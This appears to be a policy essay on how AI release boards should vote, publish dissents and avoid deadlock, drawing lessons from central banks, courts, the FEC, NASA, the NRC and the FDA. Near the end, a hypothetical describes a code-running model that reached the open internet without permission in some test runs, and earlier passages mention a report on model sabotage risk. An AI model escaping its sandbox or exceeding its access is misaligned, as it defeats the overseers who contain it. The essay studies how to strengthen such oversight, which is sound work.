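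On a board of five, a supermajority rule requiring four votes to release gives the same result as a rule letting any two members hold a release, unless somebody abstains or is absent. Suppose three members vote to release, one objects and one is absent. Under the supermajority rule, the board holds the model because the release is one vote short. Under the two-member hold, the release goes ahead because only one member has objected. The supermajority rule therefore puts the burden on those who want to release, since doubters can help stop a release by abstaining, whereas under the two-member hold they have to object.

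The two rules also diverge as boards grow. On a board of nine, a two-thirds rule, which some international panels use, takes six votes to release and four to block, while a two-member hold still takes two. A company that enlarges its board but keeps the two-member hold will get many more false holds.

A single veto gives the strongest protection against a captured board, because management has to win over every member. But it also lets the most easily alarmed member decide what is held, and if one of the five objects to everything, the board releases nothing. Under a two-member hold, the same person would raise the share of safe models held from 26% to 59%, which is bad but leaves the board able to function. A single veto also takes some courage to use, since colleagues and management will know whom to blame for the delay.

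For a small board that reviews a company's most capable models, the two-member hold seems the best of the four rules. It fits harm ratios from about 14 to 130 in the example, and it works better than a simple majority when management has filled some seats with people who never object. If two of the five members never object, it still stops 78% of unsafe models. Requiring a second vote also filters out most individual false alarms and gives a worried member a reason to show a colleague the evidence before the meeting. In Asch's experiments and the six-person mock juries, dissenters with an ally did much better than those without one, though neither tested this rule.

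The two-vote rule has costs that these figures leave out. Two members who share a source or an employer may be repeating the same mistake, so the second vote adds little unless that member has examined the evidence separately. The two could also prolong a hold to win an unrelated concession, so holds need a time limit. If an unsafe release would be only a few times as harmful as delaying a safe one, the rule is too cautious and the company should require three votes.

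If any two members of OpenAI's safety committee could put a hold on a release, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could stop one without persuading any of the members who also sit on the company's board.

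## What changes when dissents are published

OpenAI's safety committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so if Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano opposed a release and lost, nobody outside the company would learn of it. Publishing the vote would inform outsiders but also change how members argue and vote. The best evidence on this comes from central banks, where an unexpected event in 1993 gave researchers something close to an experiment.

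### Four separate choices

A body that publishes dissents has to decide whether and when to disclose the votes, the minority's reasons, and the dissenters' names. Existing bodies combine these choices in different ways.

| Body | Votes | Minority's reasons | Dissenters' names | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee | Public | Short statements, then full transcripts | Public | Votes at once, transcripts after five years |
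| Bank of England's rate-setting committee | Public | In the minutes | Public | With the decision |
| EU's Court of Justice | Secret | Secret | Secret | Never |
| European Court of Human Rights | Public | Full separate opinions | Public | With the judgment |
| Meta's Oversight Board | "Majority" and "minority" only | Summarized in the decision | Secret | With the decision |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Secret | Secret | Secret | No schedule |

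A vote count published without reasons can make dissenters look united when they disagree with each other. Three members of the Federal Reserve's committee dissented from an interest rate cut in December 2025. According to de Chazal, in *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026*, Stephen Miran wanted a larger cut, while Austan Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid wanted none. On an AI board, one member might vote against a limited release because it is too risky and another because it is too restrictive.

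Withholding names protects members less on a small board than on a large one. If OpenAI's committee published an unsigned dissent about losing control of AI, most readers would guess that Christiano wrote it. Withholding names also hides whether an objection came from a known skeptic or from a member who usually sides with management, whose dissent would be more informative.

### Why experts close ranks

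*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) explains why members might hide a disagreement even if nobody orders them to. In the paper's model, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was right, so they judge the members' competence by whether the members agree.

Suppose two reviewers each have a 50% chance of being competent. A competent reviewer always reads the evidence correctly, while an incompetent one is right half the time. If the two agree, an outsider should raise their estimate that each is competent to 60%. If they disagree, at least one of them is incompetent, and the estimate should fall to 33% for each. The disagreement hurts both reputations, so the reviewers would rather appear to agree.

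In the model, concern for reputation can also distort the decision. If a release requires both reviewers to find the evidence reassuring, some holds will result from disagreement. An outsider who sees only the decision should therefore put each reviewer's competence at 60% after a release and 45% after a hold. To look more competent, reviewers who care enough about their reputations will sometimes release an AI model they disagree about.

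The assumption that outsiders can't check the decision is more accurate when the body wrongly holds back a safe system than when it releases an unsafe one, because an unsafe release may cause harm that everyone can see. If it does, a dissenter who warned of that harm would look more competent than the majority.

Other models predict that publicity encourages posturing, because members who are confident in their ability may take unusual positions to show it to a larger audience. A board member who wants a reputation for caution might object to more releases once outsiders can count the objections.

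The main argument for publishing dissents is that members who know outsiders will read their reasons may study the evidence more carefully and find it harder to favor a friend or an employer. Publication helps only if this effect is larger than the pressure to conform or posture.

Secrecy doesn't guarantee candor either. Visser and Swank give the example of the White House meetings before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Although the meetings were private, Arthur Schlesinger, a historian advising President Kennedy, hesitated to raise his doubts for fear of seeming presumptuous in front of senior officials.

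### Testing publicity in the laboratory

In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) tested three levels of publicity on 132 students in Zurich. Pairs of students decided whether to keep a default option or change it, and a change needed both votes. Each member of a pair had a 25% chance of knowing the right answer and otherwise got a clue that was right 55% of the time. A third student, the observer, estimated how likely the members were to be well informed, and members earned more when the estimate was higher.

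If the default is holding a model and the change is releasing it, the results look like this:

| What the observer could see | Unsafe models released | Safe models held | All decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| The decision and each member's vote | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| The decision, the votes and the discussion | 16% | 51% | 33% |

Publicity made members stick to their first answer, because changing it would have shown the observer that they had been unsure. In some pairs, one member knew that the change was right while the other had a misleading clue. These pairs always made the change when only the decision was public. They failed to make it 23% of the time when votes were public, and 45% of the time when the discussion was public too. Fehrler and Hughes had wrongly predicted that publishing votes alone would do no harm, since members could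 still share information privately.

Publishing votes can be worthwhile even if it causes more errors overall, provided they are the less harmful kind. When safe and unsafe models are equally common, full publicity in this example does less harm than secrecy if an unsafe release is more than about twice as harmful as a false hold. If only one model in ten is unsafe and the error rates stay the same, an unsafe release has to be more than about 18 times as harmful. If the default were reversed, so that a model shipped unless both members voted to hold it, publicity would cut false holds and nearly double unsafe releases. A company should therefore decide what happens when members disagree before it decides whether to publish votes.

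The experiment doesn't test most of the arguments for publicity. Members couldn't improve their clues by working harder, and their pay depended on what the observer thought of them, not on whether the decision was right. Real board members usually care about both their reputation and making the right decision.

Publishing reasons did better in another experiment. In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024), pairs decided whether to take on a risky project while evaluators judged the members' ability. About half of the members based their statements partly on the evidence they had seen, although theory predicted that members who cared about their reputations would write whatever made them look good, making their statements uninformative. Evaluators learned considerably more from the decision and statements together than from the decision alone.

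The same experiment found mixed support for Visser and Swank's theory. Evaluators thought better of pairs that chose the risky project, as predicted. But pairs that cared about their reputations distorted their decisions no more often than pairs that didn't.

### The Federal Reserve's surviving transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 participants are the Federal Reserve's governors and the presidents of its regional banks, and 12 of them vote at any one time. Staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish past transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this to new ones.

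Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that their discussions weren't private. The votes were public throughout, so the change affected only the discussions. Greenspan had warned Congress that publishing the discussions would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, examined meetings from 1989 to 1997, at which Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the other members responded. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with his proposal, even after accounting for economic conditions, but they dissented in votes about as often as before. If they had come to agree with Greenspan, they would probably have dissented less in votes too, so Meade and Stasavage attribute the change to publicity.

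*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates how much disagreement changed, using meetings from 1970 to 2008. It counts a member as disagreeing if the rate they recommended was at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before publicity, which was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points. Regional presidents' disagreement fell by only 2 to 4 points. The economy also changed over those years, and the estimates adjust for that only imperfectly. The difference between the two groups' declines is better evidence, because both groups faced the same economy.

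Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for discipline as well as conformity. They used software to count words, questions and topics in the transcripts of the 19 people serving when the news broke. When discussing interest rate decisions, members made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions after 1993, but spoke 30% more words. They had begun reading prepared remarks, much as Greenspan had predicted. Some of the fall in short statements may reflect the Fed's later practice of lightly editing the transcripts.

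Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans to separate the effect of publicity from everything else that changed in those years. Newcomers have more to prove, so publicity should affect them more. The figures below compare the change among newcomers with the change among people with 20 more years of experience at the Fed, as a share of the pre-1993 average.

| What newcomers did, relative to veterans | Change after 1993 | Likely effect |
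|---|---|---|
| Cited numbers when discussing the economy | 48% more | Discipline |
| Spoke about data when discussing the economy | 24% more | Discipline |
| Made statements when discussing interest rates | 34% fewer | Conformity |
| Asked questions when discussing interest rates | 52% fewer | Conformity |
| Predicted chance of not voicing dissent | 3.5% higher | Conformity |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more and then kept quieter once Greenspan had given his view. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, they found almost none of these differences, which suggests the pattern began with the transcripts.

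To judge which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured how well a member's topics predicted what colleagues later discussed. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. But people can take up a colleague's topic without making a better decision about it.

Iaryczower and colleagues used a statistical model of what each member knew, preferred and stood to gain from a good reputation to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They found that publicity made recommendations better in recessions and worse in booms, with a gain overall. This result depends on the model because nobody can observe the right interest rate directly.

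Iaryczower and colleagues also disagree with Hansen and colleagues about why publicity might help. Members of the committee have large staffs and make decisions of great importance, so Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that publicity made them work much harder. In their model, publicity helps mainly because members suppress their own biases to look competent and impartial. Part-time directors on an AI board have fewer staff and more room to prepare better, so the pressure to work harder could matter more there than at the Fed, though directors would still need access to the test results to prepare well.

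Publicity can also make members cater to a particular audience. After 1993, regional presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own regions more closely. Similarly, if a company appoints a board member to represent its business customers, that member might argue for a release mainly because those customers will read the record.

### Moving the argument elsewhere

Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that if a committee has to publish transcripts, its members will start meeting privately beforehand. The Fed's voting record offers some support for this. According to Calomiris (2020), governors cast 208 of the 449 dissents by governors and regional presidents between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of the 76 dissents after 1993. He thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

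Governors can do this more easily than regional presidents because they work in the same buildings as the chair. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The timing doesn't prove that the transcripts led governors to voice dissent privately, since Greenspan's growing authority could have had the same effect.

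Executives and directors at an AI company can talk privately even more easily. If the company published transcripts of its release meetings, they might decide in a call the day before and read out prepared statements at the meeting. Publishing a written decision with the minority's reasons gives them less incentive to do this, because the discussion stays private.

### Named dissent at central banks

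Committee members may still dissent when their names are published. Meade (2005) reports in *The FOMC* that members of the Bank of England's committee dissented in 17% of votes in the years after mid-1998, compared with 7.5% at the Fed between 1989 and 1997. Both banks publish each member's vote, so something else must explain the difference.

The chair's power is a likely reason. At the Bank of England, the governor has one of nine votes and is sometimes outvoted. At the Fed, every policy the committee adopted between 1970 and 2008 matched the chair's proposal. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues, 2025) found that when the chair's preferred rate changed, the committee's decision moved by almost as much, while other members' preferences had a weak effect.

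They also found that members who dissented had less influence on later decisions, even after accounting for the substance of their arguments. This loss of influence comes from colleagues, so keeping a dissenter's name from the public wouldn't prevent it. If an AI company's chief executive can punish dissent by ignoring the dissenter at the next meeting, unsigned opinions will protect members only from outsiders.

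The Fed's recent votes show that outsiders learn much more from dissenters' reasons than from the number of dissents. Four members dissented at Jerome Powell's last meeting as chair in April 2026, according to EconReporter's *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed* (2026). Miran wanted a rate cut, while Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan objected to wording in the committee's statement that hinted at future cuts. EconReporter argues that officials at times disagreed more between July 2022 and September 2024, even though every vote in that period was unanimous.

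The committee removed the disputed wording under the next chair, Kevin Warsh. In July the same three members voted to raise rates, and Newsquawk expected them to publish their reasons within days (*Today's Fedspeak includes hawkish dissenters Hammack, Kashkari, Logan*, 2026). Their April dissents may have helped change the wording, but a new chair and persistent inflation could also explain the change. Because the dissenters had named the wording they opposed, outsiders could at least check whether the committee later changed it. An AI board could make its dissents as easy to follow up by asking each dissenter to state what would change their vote, such as a particular test.

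### The judicial trilemma

Courts face a further problem, because whoever appoints a judge may also decide whether the judge keeps the job. In *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue that an international court can fully have at most two of three things: independence, accountability and transparency. Independence means that judges can decide without fear of punishment. Accountability means that governments have some hold over judges, usually through reappointment. Transparency here means that outsiders can see how each judge voted.

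If governments can see a judge's votes and also decide whether to reappoint that judge, the judge has a reason to please them. A court can protect its judges by hiding their votes or by ending reappointment.

Judges on the EU's Court of Justice serve six-year terms that governments can renew. The court keeps its votes secret and issues a single judgment with no published dissents, so a government that dislikes a ruling can't tell whether the judge it nominated supported it. The European Court of Human Rights lets any judge attach a signed separate opinion. Since 2010 its judges have served a single nine-year term, so they can't lose a second term because of what they wrote. Before that, their terms were renewable, so signing an opinion carried more risk.

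Both solutions have drawbacks. Readers of a Court of Justice ruling can't tell whether it was unanimous or decided by one vote, or which arguments nearly won. At the human rights court, governments can do little about a judge who performs badly. Ending reappointment doesn't remove all pressure either, since a judge may want another job from the same government afterwards.

For an AI board, the company is in the position of the governments. If it can drop members when their terms end, publishing dissenters' names lets it identify which members to drop. Management already knows how members of an internal committee voted, so hiding their names from the public would protect them from outside pressure but not from the company. Those members need long terms that management can't renew or cut short.

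Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a poor place to start publishing named dissents. According to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), the trustees serve one-year terms, the Trust's governing agreement is not public, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override the Trust. How much a trustee would risk by dissenting depends on who controls reappointment, but longer terms would reduce that risk regardless of who controls it.

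### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board explains minority views in its published decisions but doesn't identify the panel members who considered the case. A five-member panel, with at least one member from the region concerned, considers a case about content on one of Meta's platforms. The panel tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by majority. A majority of the full Board must then approve the draft decision.

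In its 2021 decision on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, the Oversight Board criticized the company for making the suspension indefinite. A minority also wanted Facebook to require suspended users to acknowledge their wrongdoing before it let them return. Readers could consider that proposal on its merits without knowing who had made it.

The Board's trustees can renew members' three-year terms, so under Dunoff and Pollack's framework it resembles the EU's Court of Justice more than the human rights court. Anonymity also protects members from harassment over politically sensitive cases. But it prevents outsiders from noticing that a member always sides with Meta, or that the same two people always dissent.

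Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Board, want AI companies to set up independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. They recommend funding that the company can't withdraw, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and members from around the world. They would also require the company to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice. Their list doesn't mention votes or minority opinions, although readers may not learn that members disagreed if only the majority writes the published reasons.

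By its own count, the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, though "in part" could cover very small changes.

Critics have good reason to question the Board's independence and reach. Meta created it and funds it through a trust. The Board's decisions are binding only on whether particular content stays up, and Meta can reject its advice about wider policies. The Board has also decided only a few hundred cases for platforms with billions of users. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, another member, concedes that the Board's powers are "sharply limited". She still thinks Anthropic needs something similar, because its constitution for Claude gives users no way to contest a decision and includes no independent review.

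An AI release board could more safely copy the Board's practice of publishing minority views than its narrow remit. A body that only reviews individual complaints after release would act too late to stop a model whose weights are already public.

### Published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No leading AI company publishes dissents from its release decisions. The closest practice is to publish critical reviews of a company's own risk assessment. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including Claude Opus 4, along with two reviews. An internal team that tests the company's safety arguments wrote one, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the other.

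Both reviews accepted the report's main conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible, but disagreed with parts of the argument, so they were closer to concurrences than to dissents. Such disagreements are useful because readers can see which parts of the argument the conclusion depends on. If one of those parts is weaker for a later model, the conclusion may no longer hold.

Neither review reversed the conclusion or took the model out of service. Claude Opus 4 had been available since May, so the reviewers' disagreements came too late to affect its release. Their main effect was to show outsiders how strong the company's case was. To affect a release, reviewers would have to finish before it, and the company would have to answer their objections in writing.

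Before the judges of the EU's Court of Justice decide a case, an official called an advocate general often publishes a signed opinion on how they should rule. The advocate general has no vote, and the judges can reject the opinion. An outside reviewer could publish a similar opinion on an AI model, which would give the public a signed, reasoned alternative to the board's decision even if the board's votes stayed secret. The reviewer could not replace a dissenting member, because a member can also report what the board overlooked in its discussion.

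### Dissents that contain dangerous information

Some dissents would be unsafe to publish in full. Suppose a virologist on a release board objects that a biology test left out the hardest steps in making a pathogen. Publishing those steps could help someone make the pathogen. The virologist could instead publish a sentence saying that the test omitted important steps, so a good score is weak evidence of safety. A regulator with the right clearance could read the full dissent.

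Redaction lets the majority remove embarrassing material by claiming it is dangerous to publish. To prevent this, the dissenter should write the public version, and a security officer should have to give a reason for each cut. If the two disagree, someone outside the company should decide. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, doesn't require companies to publish dissents, but its redaction rules are a useful model. Companies may redact the safety documents they must publish, but they have to describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows and keep the full text for five years.

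Delaying publication works for information that stops being dangerous. For example, a board could withhold the details of a software flaw until engineers have fixed it, then publish the complete dissent. When it makes its decision, the board should set the date or condition for publication so that the majority can't keep postponing it. Some information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, may never become safe to publish.

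Delaying publication for years protects candor much less than keeping the discussion confidential. The Fed keeps its meeting transcripts secret for five years, yet members began to speak differently as soon as they knew the transcripts would be published. Five years is also far too long for a decision about an AI release, since the company will have replaced the model many times by then. A board that wants frank discussion should keep the discussion confidential and promptly publish a short statement of the minority's reasons.

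A board can also send a dissent to a regulator instead of publishing it. This could preserve much of the whistleblower effect and shield the dissenter from public pressure. But it works only if the regulator receives the dissent before the release and has the staff to understand it and the power to respond. The attorneys general who negotiated OpenAI's restructuring could ask for such dissents.

When dissents are secret, the public has to rely on the regulator to act on them, and the regulator may be overworked or reluctant to confront a powerful company. The board could make neglect easier to spot by publishing how many releases it reviewed each year, how many drew a confidential dissent, and how many of those dissents the regulator answered before the model was released.

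## How to stop disagreement from blocking every decision

A board can give its minority real power and publish the minority's reasons, yet still fail because it never finishes arguing. To prevent that, a company first has to tell whether the board is stalling or being careful.

### What counts as stalling

A board stalls if it reaches no decision by its deadline, decides too late to change what happens, or keeps reopening a settled question without new evidence. A vote to hold a model isn't stalling, even if the hold lasts for months, because the company knows the decision and can start fixing the problem.

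Without a deadline, it is hard to tell whether an oversight body is stalling or being careful. Zico Kolter testified that his committee's requests for information had often delayed OpenAI's models. Those delays may have been worthwhile, but to judge that, outsiders would need to know when each decision was due and what the committee learned from waiting.

### Who gains from delay

If a model can't be released until the board approves it, a member who opposes release and expects to lose Friday's vote can still block release by preventing the vote, perhaps by asking for another report or staying away so that there is no quorum. If the model will be released on Friday unless the board objects, preventing the vote guarantees its release, so the members who favor release benefit from prolonging the meeting.

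The default outcome also affects how quickly the board gets information from the company, which has the test logs. If the model stays on hold until the board votes, the company has good reason to answer questions quickly because each delay costs it money. If the model instead ships automatically at a deadline, the company can stall until then. This favors holding new models by default, particularly when the company plans to publish the weights, which it couldn't take back. But an understaffed board will then hold back models that are safe to release simply because it fails to meet.

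If an oversight board does nothing, a model that is already running usually keeps running. OpenAI's cyber evaluation continued in June 2026 after the company's responders advised that it didn't have to be stopped. A charter could reverse that default by requiring a 48-hour pause in a test after a serious incident, unless the board votes to resume it. Pausing a service that millions of people rely on would do more harm, so for those services the charter might require switching off only the capability involved.

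### Ties at the Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)*, Congress designed the commission to prevent partisan enforcement. Democrats and Republicans have had equal shares of its six seats, and its main powers require four votes, so neither party can act alone. If the commissioners split three to three, the suspected violator goes unpunished, so deadlock favors commissioners who want less enforcement.

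The design once produced few ties. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the FEC deadlocked on 1% of 2,600 enforcement votes in the four years ending in 2007, but on more than 13% of 760 cases in the next four. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for changes to the commission, cites a former commissioner's finding that the share of cases with a deadlock on at least one allegation rose from 4.2% in 2006 to 37.5% in 2016. Civil penalties fell from $5.6 million to $595,000 over the same period. The four-vote rule did not change, so the commissioners must have grown further apart in their views, much as appeals judges did.

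The FEC's deadlock rate depends heavily on which votes and cases are counted. *Supplemental Responses*, by the Republican commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, gave Congress figures for 451 cases that the FEC had discussed in closed session and finished by May 2023. In 64% of them, at least one vote ended with no position having four supporters. Every vote except the one to close the file ended that way in only 14%. The commissioners argued that even these figures exaggerate the problem, because members often propose motions they expect to fail, either to test support or to record a preference. Adding 168 cases that the FEC settled with a single vote outside those sessions lowers the two rates to 46.7% and 10.3%.

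The lower rate is closer to what most people mean by deadlock, but it misses cases where commissioners split on the main charge and agreed on a minor one. Even 10% would be a serious failure rate for a board reviewing AI models.

One member can end a deadlock by changing sides. AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024) describes how one Democrat joined three Republicans to loosen limits on political fundraising and spending. The commission's four-vote rule meant that decisions needed support from both parties, but one commissioner from the second party was enough.

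Since spring 2025 the FEC has had the more basic problem of lacking a quorum. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the lapse had lasted 19 months, after President Trump fired one commissioner and others resigned. Two commissioners remained, with more than 300 enforcement cases waiting. About a third of those cases were nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

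On December 7, 2026, the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, who would bring the FEC up to the required four members. But as Cooksey and colleagues note, the law requires four votes no matter how many commissioners are serving, so each of the four would have a veto.

Management could disable an AI board in the same way, by leaving seats empty. The charter should name alternates in advance and set a deadline for someone outside management to fill any vacancy. If the board still lacks a quorum, new models should stay on hold so that the company gains nothing from the empty seats.

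### One veto in the Polish parliament

In Poland's old parliament, the Sejm, any deputy could block a decision alone, as any commissioner could on a four-member Federal Election Commission (FEC). Under the *liberum veto*, one deputy's objection could also end a session and cancel everything it had already passed. Before 1652, deputies usually bargained until objectors gave way. That year Władysław Siciński blocked an extension of the session, and others later followed his example. About a third of the roughly 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one Sejm completed its business.

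Foreign governments and rich nobles learned to pay deputies to object. They benefited from the default, a state with low taxes and a small army, and needed to buy only one vote to preserve it. Reformers got around the veto by calling a special kind of Sejm that decided by majority, and the constitution of May 3, 1791 abolished the veto. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. The veto was only one cause of Poland's collapse, but it had long prevented reforms that might have strengthened the state.

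Letting any one member of an AI board veto decisions would be less dangerous if an objection could stop only the release under discussion and the objector had to give a reason. The board would still be vulnerable to pressure on its weakest member, which is another reason to require two members to place a hold.

Mixed panels of appeals judges also disagree, but they almost always reach a decision because two of the three votes are enough and the court can replace a judge who withdraws. The FEC deadlocks because it is evenly split and needs more than half the votes to act. A company can therefore seat people who disagree without creating the same deadlock.

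### Challenger and the burden of proof

A body can also make a timely decision that is wrong because it asks too much of its objectors. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints, and recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers disputed their evidence. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to confer privately, overruled the engineers and told NASA it could launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

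NASA normally expected a contractor to show that a launch was safe. Roger Boisjoly, one of the contractor's engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that this time he and his colleagues had to prove the launch was unsafe. They couldn't, because the coldest earlier flight had the worst O-ring damage but a warm flight had some too, which made the link with temperature look weak.

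The engineers' data left out the flights without damage. When the commission included them, it found damage on all four flights with the coldest joints, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been below 1%. The evidence for delay was available that night, but nobody had put it together. If the people who wanted to launch had been required to show that the seals would work in the cold, the lack of this analysis would have been a reason to wait.

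The officials who made the final launch decision also didn't know that the engineers had objected. An AI oversight board can prevent this by requiring every recommendation to include the strongest written objection to it.

The board can put the burden of proof on those who want a release without requiring them to prove that nothing can go wrong, which no shuttle launch or model release could satisfy. The board should decide what evidence is enough before anyone sees the results, so that neither side can change the standard to suit itself.

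### Dissent procedures at NASA and the nuclear regulator

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Engineers had wanted photographs of possible damage to its wing, and investigators found that the engineers had again been expected to prove the shuttle was in danger. NASA now has a formal dissent procedure. Team members can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or ask higher management to review it. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and where they differ, and the managers one level up decide. The level above those managers is also notified, which makes the dispute harder to hide. In an emergency, the two sides can argue their cases orally and do the paperwork later.

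The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate procedures for disagreeing with draft documents and with established positions. An employee who worked on a draft can file a "non-concurrence". Employees can challenge an established position by filing a "differing professional opinion" (NRC, 2023).

| | NASA formal dissent | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
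| Who may file | Members of a program or project team | Employees who helped write or review a draft | Most employees and contractors |
| Who answers | Managers one level up | The official who signs the document | An office director or regional administrator, advised by a panel |
| By when | Promptly; no fixed number of days | 11–15 business days since 2026; the average had been 59 | 11–21 business days since 2026; the goal had been 135 |
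| Appeal | Up to NASA's Administrator | None on the draft, but the employee can file a differing opinion later | To the executive director or the commissioners until 2025; none now |

The panel for a differing opinion normally has three members, one of them from a list the objector supplies. Its chair can't be the objector's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The objector must propose alternatives and describe the likely consequences if the agency rejects their view. An employee who fears exposure can ask a manager to file on their behalf. The rules forbid reprisals and give employees paid time to prepare their case, but objectors must still carry out the final decision. They can't raise the same issue again without significant new information.

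The NRC told Congress in 2025 that employees had filed 63 differing opinions since 2008. They appealed 25 of the decisions, and one appeal changed the outcome. The agency abolished appeals, saying they weren't worth the resources. That may be right, but a 4% success rate could also mean that senior officials rarely overrule the managers who report to them. Whether the appeals were worthwhile depends on how serious the one corrected mistake was, which the report doesn't explain.

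In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that staff use the formal dissent procedures at most about ten times a year, out of thousands of decisions. Formal dissent therefore can't be slowing most of the agency's work. The NRC has begun relieving staff of their other duties while they review a dissent, which saves time without ignoring anything the objector wrote. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

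In a riskier change, the NRC now rates each dissent's importance for safety and, under the plan it gave Congress, closes those it rates low without further action. This stops trivial disputes from taking months, but a serious warning can go unreviewed if an official underrates it. On an AI board, someone outside the team that wants the release should do the rating.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) found that staff didn't always understand or trust the agency's procedure for dissent. Of the 43 people interviewed who had filed or handled non-concurrences, 70% misunderstood their own rights or duties. Some objectors thought the process had succeeded if managers considered their view, while some of the officials who signed the documents thought it was enough for the view to be raised. The agency also didn't know how many cases there had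 been.

Three employees' performance ratings fell after they filed objections, though the auditors found nothing in the appraisals linking the lower ratings to the objections. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a later survey in which three-quarters of participants reported poor reviews after they objected. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

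These are the objectors' own accounts, and some objectors may have had poor reviews for other reasons. The NRC's internal study, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found no conclusive evidence of widespread reprisals but concluded that fear of them may keep employees quiet. An AI company that forbids retaliation should therefore also compare objectors' ratings and promotions with those of similar colleagues, and give the results to someone outside management.

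### Advice without a veto at the FDA

Another way to prevent deadlock is to have the divided group advise and someone else decide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with its advisory committees. Outside experts discuss a drug or device in public and vote, but the agency makes the decision, usually with a target date. A tied vote can be embarrassing for the FDA, but the agency can still decide.

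The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the agency departed from about 22% of committee recommendations made from 2008 to 2015. Daval and colleagues (2023) looked only at drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the agency followed favorable votes more often than unfavorable ones. It approved 97% of new drugs after a favorable vote and refused 67% after an unfavorable one.

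Advisers who can't block a decision can still make their disagreement public, as they did when the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021. None of the eleven advisory committee members had voted that the main supporting trial was adequate evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway because it reduced a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and three members resigned in protest. The committee's public vote let doctors and insurers see how little support the decision had among the agency's own advisers.

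An AI company could adopt this arrangement, but its executives profit from a release in a way that FDA officials don't profit from an approval. The company could therefore let executives hold back a model the board wants to release, but require an outside reviewer's consent before they release one the board has rejected. In either case, the executives should have to answer the board's reasons in writing.

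### One contested release on a board of seven

A board that makes the decision itself needs a procedure that gives objectors time without letting them delay the decision indefinitely. Suppose a seven-member board is reviewing a model that writes and runs code. The model stays in the laboratory until four members vote to release it. Any two members can impose one hold of ten business days.

On day 1, all seven members vote at the same time, five to two for release. One objector, a security engineer, has read logs in which the model got onto the open internet without permission in 2 of 200 test runs. The other changed sides after seeing the logs. Under simple majority rule the model would be released, but the two objectors impose a hold.

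By day 2, the objectors have to list the evidence that would satisfy them. They ask for an explanation of both escapes, 300 new runs without an escape, and a drill showing that the company can cut off all access to the model within an hour. They ask for 300 runs because a model that still escaped 1% of the time would get through that many without an escape only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean result would be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen.

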